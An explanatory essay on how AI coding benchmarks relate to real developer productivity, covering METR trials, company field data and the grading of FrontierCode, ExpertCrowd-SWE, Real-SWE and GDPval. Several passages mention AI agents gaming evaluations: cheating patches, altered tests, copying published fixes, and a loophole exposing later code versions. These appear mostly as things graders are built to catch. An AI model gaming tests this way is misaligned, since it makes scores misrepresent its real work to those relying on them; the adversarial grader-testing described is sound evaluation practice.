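A lower score on short requests doesn't necessarily mean that a model understood less. Suppose the original issue says that a function should return an empty list when it finds nothing, and the short version says only that the function crashes. A patch that returns "none" would be a reasonable response to the short version, but it would fail a test written for the original. Shortening the request can therefore create false failures unless someone also loosens the tests.

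Developers can make up for a vague request by answering questions. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a study of Microsoft's own engineers, quotes one senior developer who said a coding assignment often took 5 to 10 prompts to clarify what the developer wanted, plus several more to report errors. Each round lasted 10 to 15 minutes, so the clarifications alone would take between 50 minutes and two and a half hours. The developer didn't mind, because most of that time was free for reviewing other people's code or attending meetings.

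Testing a model on full issues without conversation gives it clearer requests than it would usually get, while testing it on short requests without conversation removes the normal way to clear up misunderstandings. Ordinary use probably falls somewhere between the two, depending on how well the model notices when it needs to ask a question. Neither test measures that ability.

### Two trials by METR

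The most direct way to find out whether a tool saves time is to let developers use it on some tasks, forbid it on others, and compare the times. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, most an hour or two long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task.

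Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would reduce their working time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

This result surprised many people because the best models then could already resolve roughly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR now thinks its maintainer study makes the slowdown slightly less puzzling. The participants also knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would.

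The first trial is best read as evidence about the models in use at the time. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant found the slowdown believable for those models but much harder to believe for those released since, and warned that citing the figure three months later would be a mistake. The participant had also held back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, and had not submitted large new pieces of work because they were hard to define. The trial may therefore have missed some of the tasks on which AI helped most.

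That problem nearly ruined the second trial, which began in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

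METR considers even these figures a poor guide to the true effect, which was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made people choosier. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

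Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI reduces her total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If she leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing developers and tasks. Its assumptions about them raised the estimated overall speedup from about 6% to 20%. The analyst deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a high figure and did not offer 20% as a best guess. The analysis suggests that the selection problem could hide a moderate gain, but the trial itself can't establish its size.

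### Field data from 2026

By 2026, so many developers used AI that researchers could study its use in company records instead of trials. These records cover far more people than METR's trials, but the developers chose when and how much to use AI. Most of these studies count merged pull requests, which reflect the maintainer's decision but are a weak measure of the work's value.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two command-line agents, in January 2026. They used data from colleagues who had adopted neither tool to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more than that estimate, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%, and the increase showed no clear sign of fading over nearly four months. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened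 in October 2025 and found no effect. Engineers at Microsoft already had older AI tools, so the 24% is a gain on top of whatever those tools contributed. The researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells such tools.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software firm where the gains were larger. In June 2025, its technology chief told engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The firm put no limit on spending for AI tools. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

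A public target of this kind gives developers a reason to game it, as Goodhart's law describes. The simplest way would have been to split the same work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The gain also followed each developer's own use of AI instead of starting when the firm announced the target.

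He and colleagues compared developers with others at the firm in the same month to separate the effect of AI from other changes there. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Heavy users' output rose about threefold and light users' output did not rise, though productive people may simply use AI more. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, but neither estimate was statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

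The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. The smaller gain in older code may seem surprising, because models score highly on SWE-bench, which draws on long-established projects. But the firm's older code also used different technology, and it was private, so models could not have learned it in training as they may have learned Django.

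With more code to review, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse merged changes more often than before, but faults that nobody looked for may take longer to appear.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck in records from 718 firms. After a firm adopted coding agents, its developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of planned pieces of work the firm finished did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more code back for revision. The researchers found no sign that the finished pieces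 had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain.

#### Evidence of larger gains

The company records end in March or April 2026, and models have improved since then. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot that avoids the problem of missing tasks by giving everybody the same one. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But the pilot covers a single task, on which progress is easy to measure.

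People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are also high. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work, meaning how much more useful work they produced. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents also estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025, although METR's trial that spring had measured a slowdown. The two groups did different kinds of work, so both results could be right. But the trial's participants misjudged the effect on their own time by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to discount self-reports. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

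METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate is also partly circular as evidence of whether benchmarks reflect usefulness, because METR measured the improvement using benchmark results.

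### Why scores and productivity come apart

A small calculation helps to explain how a model could pass half the tests and still slow people down. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt produces a patch the developer can use, *h* the time she would need to do the task herself, and *c* the time she spends writing the request and checking the result. If a failed attempt is worthless and she then does the task by hand, her average saving is

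saving = p·h − c.

The table applies this to the averages from METR's maintainer study, with invented times.

| Situation | p | h | c | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests is enough | 58% | 60 min | 25 min | 10 min |
| A maintainer must accept the patch | 33% | 60 min | 25 min | −5 min |
| The same, but the developer does other work while the agent runs | 33% | 60 min | 10 min | 10 min |
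| The same as the second row, for a newcomer to the project | 33% | 180 min | 25 min | 35 min |

The first two rows show that a benchmark score can suggest a gain when the developer loses time. In the last two rows, the same weak model is useful because it takes less of her attention or replaces slower work. The last row slightly overstates the benefit, since a newcomer would also take longer to check the patch.

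Real failures often create less work than the formula assumes, because a rejected patch may need only a few corrections. They can also create more if the developer misses a fault that somebody has to find and repair later.

Even a large saving on coding may do little for a team's output. Dubach (2026) puts the writing of code at 25% to 35% of the work of making software. If coding is a share *w* of the work and becomes *s* times faster while everything else stays the same, the whole process becomes

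1 / (1 − w + w/s)

times faster. With *w* at 30%, doubling the speed of coding gives a gain of 18%, and even instant coding gives only 43%. The formula, known as Amdahl's law, fits the small effect on finished work that Chen and Stratton found. But it assumes that the other steps don't change. At the firm with the doubling target, AI also took over much of the reviewing, so the limit on coding gains alone did not apply. Whether this was a good bargain depends on how many faults the automated reviewers let through.

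Productivity can also rise while benchmark scores stay the same. At the same firm, output grew as developers gained experience with the tools, and He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after any of three model releases. They could not measure this precisely because few developers still worked without AI by then. A saturated benchmark such as Verified would also show little of any further gain.

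Finally, developers with a new tool take on different work. One Microsoft developer used an agent to split a huge test project into five files, which the developer would never have attempted before. No benchmark of existing issues includes such work, because nobody would have begun it without the tool. METR distinguishes between gains on the tasks people did before AI, gains on the tasks they do with it, and gains in the value of their work. Suppose a developer uses an agent to build a chart in one hour that would have taken her 20 hours by hand, but her team would have thought it worth only two hours of her time. She may truthfully report that AI made her 20 times faster on that task, although the value of her hour only doubled.

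## How newer repository tasks are written, graded and kept private

SWE-bench's method produces thousands of tasks cheaply, but each task has a public answer and tests designed for that answer. In 2026, several companies began paying engineers to write tasks and graders for benchmarks. OpenAI encouraged this change in July, when it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new evaluations built with experienced developers (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 2026).

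### Tasks written by maintainers

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had released the first version of FrontierCode a month earlier, on 8 June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for 36 repositories they help maintain. They spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*. The whole set therefore took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

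FrontierCode gives an agent a short description of the change, about a third as long as a typical SWE-Bench Pro prompt, along with the project's general rules for testing and style. The agent has to infer everything else from the code, as an outside contributor would. SWE-Bench Pro's prompts list the requirements, but FrontierCode deliberately leaves some unstated, which is fair only if a competent contributor could work them out.

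In October's FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition gave particular weight to a kind of unstated requirement it calls "thoroughness". For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of the program, and the agent has to fix the same bug in a neighbouring part too. The maintainer of the time-sheet program made the same demand when she rejected a patch that left the faulty subtraction in the monthly summary.

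### From one verdict to a list of criteria

FrontierCode grades each patch with a rubric, a list of criteria that the task's author wrote and weighted. The table shows the main kinds of check.

| What the author wants to know | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | It runs prepared tests |
| Does the project still build and pass its existing checks? | It runs the project's own commands |
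| Do the agent's own tests detect the fault? | It runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Does the patch change only what it needs to? | It limits which files the patch may change and by how much |
| Is the code readable and in keeping with the project? | A language model compares it with a written standard |

The third check runs the agent's new test on the old code to catch a common weakness, a test that passes even when the bug is present. If an agent repaired the night-shift bug and added a test for a shift from 09:00 to 17:00, the test would pass both before and after the repair, so it would not catch the bug if it returned. Failing on the old code does not prove that a test is good, though, because the test may fail for an irrelevant reason, such as calling a function that the patch introduced.

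For complex tasks, a language model may also adapt the prepared tests to the agent's choice of names and wording before the grader runs them. A patch like the one for Pylint, which failed only because it lacked a function called `get_annotation`, would then pass. But the model may adapt a test so loosely that a faulty patch also passes, as happened when Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen tests in SWE-bench Verified.

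The author marks some criteria as blockers, meaning faults for which a maintainer would refuse the patch. If *w* is the weight of each criterion and *c* is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 otherwise, then

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ if the patch meets every blocker, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the rubric for the time-sheet task gives 0.5 to correct night shifts, 0.3 to a correct monthly summary and 0.2 to clear code. The developer's first patch meets every criterion except the monthly summary, so it earns 0.7. If the summary is a blocker, the score drops to zero. Under SWE-bench's rules, the same patch would get full marks because it passed every test.

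Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every blocker. Failing patches score 0 and passing patches score at most 1, so the pass rate is at least as high as the average score. At a FrontierCode score of 45%, maintainers would therefore refuse at most 55% of the patches, and fewer if any passing patch scored below 1.

### A warning printed in two parts

One FrontierCode task shows how strict a blocker can be. A C++ program prints warnings from many places in its code, and the maintainer wants the agent to find them all and convert them to use a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. The function must add the prefix "warning:" and always print to standard error, the channel programs use for problems.

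Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer expects the agent to send the whole message through the new function, as in this invented example:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This file is out of date.\n"
              << "Update it before you continue.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the others directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

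```
LOG_WARNING() << "This file is out of date.\n";
std::cerr << "Update it before you continue.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, so no ordinary test of the program's output could distinguish them. But the rubric treats the difference as a blocker, and Opus 4.8 failed the task. Lu and colleagues defend this by noting that someone may later change where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output. If the project began writing warnings to a file, the first line of this message would go to the file and the second would still appear on the screen.

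The requirement seems fair, since the maintainer asked for a single function to handle all warnings, and a warning that partly bypasses it defeats the purpose. A score of zero is harder to justify. A reviewer would probably leave a one-line comment, and the agent could correct the patch in a minute, yet the patch gets the same score as one that does not compile. Zero is a reasonable score if the aim is to measure whether the maintainer would merge the patch as it stands, but it is a poor measure of how much work the patch would save.

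### Attempts to fool the grader

FrontierCode task writers must test their own rubrics before Cognition accepts a task. Each writer acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete patch. The writer then submits a valid solution that differs from the reference patch, to check whether the grader wrongly rejects it. Cognition also uses its agent Devin to look for ways to cheat the grader.

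Criteria that depend on judgement need a further check, because two working patches may deserve different scores. Each author therefore writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result, and for some tasks the researchers try to solve the problem themselves.

Lu and colleagues describe FrontierCode's 81% improvement in two ways. In the summary, they say it has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro, where false positives are only the wrong patches that pass. Later in the announcement, they say it produces 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", and misclassifications would also include correct patches that fail.

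The two claims have different consequences. Datacurve roughly estimates that Pro has a false-pass rate of 8.5% and a false-failure rate of 24%. Cutting only the false-pass rate by 81% would reduce it to 1.6%. By the formula for grading errors, a true gap of ten points between two models would then appear as 7.4 points. Cutting both rates by 81% would also reduce the false-failure rate to 4.6%, and the same gap would appear as 9.4 points.

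### Scores from June and October

Cognition named the full set of 150 tasks Extended, the hardest 100 Main and the hardest 50 Diamond. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Assuming that Opus 4.8 ran at the same setting throughout, it scored about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. The choice of tasks therefore greatly affected how close the benchmark looked to being solved.

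Cognition ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort and reported the best level. This slightly favors models with more levels, for the same reason that a developer gains by testing several variants.

FrontierCode 1.1 tightened the rules on internet use. Version 2.0, released on 27 October, draws on 55% more repositories than version 1.1 and has 43% more blockers, and its reference patches change 89% more lines on average. The table shows Cognition's scores for eight models on both versions.

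| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

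The gap between the best and worst model grew from about 11 points to 28. The top two models' scores fell much less than the others', which suggests that the larger changes and added blockers revealed differences that the older tasks didn't. Developers may also have prepared their models for tasks like those in version 1.1, but the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

Cognition runs FrontierCode and also makes SWE-2, one of the models tested on it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model in September with a FrontierCode 1.1 score within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's. On Terminal-Bench 4, which another organisation runs, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. That gap could suggest that FrontierCode favours SWE-2, but SWE-2 also beat Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE, which Cognition does not run, and it dropped from third place to sixth in FrontierCode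 2.0.

Cognition also has a commercial relationship with some of the other companies whose models FrontierCode tests. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) reports that Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin. This is a good reason to want results from someone else, though it is not evidence of bias. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* provides some, from its own version of FrontierCode 2.0 with 132 tasks and three attempts at each. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, so matching scores in those two places come from a single measurement.

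### Partial credit in ExpertCrowd-SWE

ExpertCrowd-SWE, published in November 2026 by the freelance-talent company Toptal, has 100 tasks from 87 projects in 11 programming languages. The typical request is 148 words, but the typical reference patch changes 471 lines. The engineers who write the tasks are not allowed to base them on bugs already fixed in public. Most propose a new change to a recent version of a project they know well, sometimes prompted by an unresolved issue. The models that attempted the tasks in October therefore could not have trained on a published fix or looked one up.

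Vrdoljak and colleagues also restrict how engineers can make a task hard. A task may involve several parts of a program, a real trade-off or a convention that the agent can discover from the code. It must not depend on a fact that appears nowhere in the repository, or require one particular solution without any hint of it in the request. A reviewer must approve the engineers' plan before they build anything. They may use AI to set up the environment, but not to invent the task or write the reference patch. Of the 39 engineers who contributed, 17 had tasks in the final set.

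The grader awards partial credit for meeting weighted criteria, with a median of ten per task. Failing a blocker caps the score, for example at 60%, instead of reducing it to zero. The first time-sheet patch, which earned 70% before the blocker, would score 60% under that cap and zero on FrontierCode. Fourteen tasks have "gates", such as a rule against altering the project's own tests, and breaking one reduces the score to zero.

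#### Checking the grader with known answers

Before release, Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each grader on patches whose correct score they already knew. The reference patch had to score 100%, while the original code and a patch that only added a comment both had to score zero. As further controls, 42 tasks include a lazy patch that must score low, 30 include a cheating patch that must fail, and 35 include a different valid solution that must pass.

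The last group protects best against overly strict tests, but 65 of the 100 tasks have no such control. The researchers plan to have an independent judge check the grading of real attempts, which would give a direct estimate of how often that grading is wrong.

#### Results for seven models

The table shows the average score, the share of attempts that earned full credit, and the number of tasks where all five attempts earned full credit.

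| Model | Average score | Attempts with full credit | Tasks with full credit every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 0 |

Partial credit helps rank weaker models that almost never complete a task. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 would be less than three points apart if only full credit counted, but their average scores differ by nearly eight points. However, the average can make a model seem more useful than it is. Gemini 3.8 Flash earned 40% of the available credit but fully completed fewer than one in 25 attempts. The share of patches that a maintainer would accept probably lies between the two figures, because some of the missing credit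 is for minor criteria.

Chance could explain the gap between the two leaders, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra more often earned it on all five attempts. A team would therefore prefer Opus 5.5 if it can check several attempts and choose the best, and GPT-6 Astra if it wants to rely on a single attempt.

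The researchers discarded and repeated attempts that reached a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5, which may have affected the models' ranking. Someone using the model at work would count most of those attempts as failures. If they had been scored as zeros, Opus 5.5 would have scored about 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra.

The blockers and gates had little effect on the results. Without them, Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points higher and GPT-6 Astra 2.9, and the ranking would have stayed the same. The absolute scores depend much more on the choice of tasks, since the researchers selected the final 100 because they were difficult for current models. Opus 5.5's score of 67.3% is therefore not an estimate of how much of an engineer's ordinary work it can do.

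### Real code from private companies

Both benchmarks rely mostly on public projects, which models have probably seen in training even if they have not seen the fixes. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) instead describes ten tasks that use private code licensed from companies. These businesses include an events app with over 200,000 users and a financial service that has processed more than 100,000 bank statements.

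In one task, the agent must add tax to a billing system that issues every invoice without it. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate for the buyer's address from an outside tax service, and some charge no tax. Certain customers are exempt whichever method the business uses. The agent must also handle addresses that the tax service rejects, report completed sales to the service, and show both parties' VAT numbers on invoices within Europe. The request explains these rules in a paragraph but does not name the files to change. The agent works with simulated versions of the tax service and the company's ledger, so its mistakes don't affect real money.

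Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and harness, using the harness a company's engineers would normally use. Each combination attempted every task eight times, for 640 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%.

Real-SWE has only ten tasks, though each model attempts every task eight times. Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by four successful runs out of 80. If a model tended either to pass all eight attempts at a task or to fail them all, the standard error of a score near 39% would be about 15 points. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 17 points. Real-SWE gives good examples of company work, and its low scores suggest that such work remains difficult for agents, but it can't show which of these two models is better at it. Specific Labs is also a commercial company, and outsiders can't inspect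 the licensed code to check its grading.

### What realistic design costs

Real work is hard to grade consistently. An engineer with the invoice task would ask the finance department what to do about a rejected address, and the answer might depend on whom she asked. None of the three benchmarks includes such a conversation. ExpertCrowd-SWE's verdicts also don't depend on the network, the current time or chance, and language models decide only 0.85% of the total marks. This makes the grading easy to repeat but favours requirements that a program can check. FrontierCode covers more of what a reviewer cares about, such as readability, but relies more on a model's judgement.

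When a benchmark uses private code with no fix published online, agents can keep the internet access they would have at work. Cursor had to block most internet access to stop agents from copying published fixes, and it gives this as a reason for preferring private repositories in its own benchmark.

Adding tasks is expensive because experts have to write them. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the choice of tasks gives Opus 5.5's score a margin of error of 4.7 points, while random variation between runs adds only 1.9, so running the models again would improve precision very little. Halving the larger margin would take four times as many tasks. At FrontierCode's 40 hours per task, the extra 300 would require 12,000 hours of expert work. An organiser could instead spend those hours checking the existing tasks more thoroughly, which would reduce grading errors but not the margin.

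The maintainers' judgements are also only partly reliable. METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of human patches that their own projects had already merged, so a blocker may reflect one person's taste. An agent that contributes to that person's project has to satisfy that person anyway. For a company choosing a model for its own code, strict but idiosyncratic rules matter less if they differ from task to task and roughly cancel out. Organisers could measure the problem by having a second maintainer of each project mark the blockers independently and publishing how often the two agree.

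### Secret tasks and the audit trail

Cognition keeps all of FrontierCode's tasks private, while Toptal has released 24 of its 100. Secrecy keeps tasks out of public training data, although anyone testing a commercial model usually has to send them to the developer's servers. Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks for faults, as OpenAI did with SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks when it concluded that about 30% were broken.

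Ganhotra wants benchmark organisers to publish "no leaderboard without an audit trail". His article, which *Communications of the ACM* has accepted for publication, describes an engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director cannot tell that the model may have passed some tasks from memory or that some tasks had hidden requirements. The audit trail would show the audit results, the hidden requirements, a second score on cleaner tasks, the tasks reviewers removed, the organisers' precautions against leaks, and the remaining uncertainty.

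Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, which now appear in product announcements. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not explain what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it.

Some organisers already follow parts of the proposal. Terminal-Bench requires a full record of every passing run on its 2.0 leaderboard. NIST recommends publishing such records and notes that SWE-bench's logs let outsiders measure the effect of a loophole that gave agents access to later versions of the code. When the tasks must stay private, NIST suggests releasing a representative sample.

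ExpertCrowd-SWE's 24 public tasks come with their graders and results, so outsiders can look for faults in them. If a new model later did much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, that could also reveal contamination. With so few public tasks, though, the gap would have to be about 11 points to be unlikely to be due to chance, judging by how much Opus 5.5's scores vary between tasks.

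The proposal is harder to carry out for a fully private benchmark, because listing the hidden requirements would reveal part of the answers. Cognition could still publish separate rates for false passes and false failures, which would clear up the confusion over the 81% figure. It could also let an outside auditor inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but an auditor with no product on the leaderboard would have less to gain from a favourable result.

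### Work that has no tests

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had experts write tasks for jobs where a computer can seldom check the result. The professionals they recruited had 14 years of experience on average and based the 1,320 tasks on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. The average task would take an expert about seven hours. A model might have to produce a spreadsheet, a slide presentation or a legal document, using up to 38 background files.

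For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. The model's work was sometimes recognizable by its style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so differences in professional taste are at least as much of a problem here as in code review. They also took appearance into account. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, including how its documents looked, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Clients do care how a report looks, but the score doesn't separate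 better presentation from better analysis.

Grading each model also took about a year of full-time work. Each model made three attempts at each of the 220 tasks, and three experts judged every attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons at over an hour each. OpenAI therefore trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for them.

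Others have since used general-purpose models as judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that three such models agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of GDPval comparisons, and that one of them matched human experts in 23 of 32 cases (72%). That match rate is close to the rate at which experts agree with one another, but with only 32 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 87%. Models may agree with one another because they share preferences, so their agreement is weak evidence that their judgments are correct.

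GDPval's tasks come from real jobs, but like well-formed questions, they include all the necessary context. The model gets one attempt and can't ask questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, performance fell. They acknowledge that finding out what a job requires is often part of the work. They also left out tasks that depend on talking to other people or on unwritten knowledge.

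SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, objects to GDPval's choice of occupations. Its rival benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 fields where the firm expects advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology and law, rather than those with the largest share of the economy. The best model scored 12% when *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced the benchmark on 2 November. GDPx is more informative about models' limits in a few demanding fields, but GDPval is the better guide to how widely they could be used across office work.

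The model that ranks first overall on one of these benchmarks may be the wrong choice for a particular job. GDPx has 206 tasks, which 14 specialist partners helped create. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall but did badly at software engineering.
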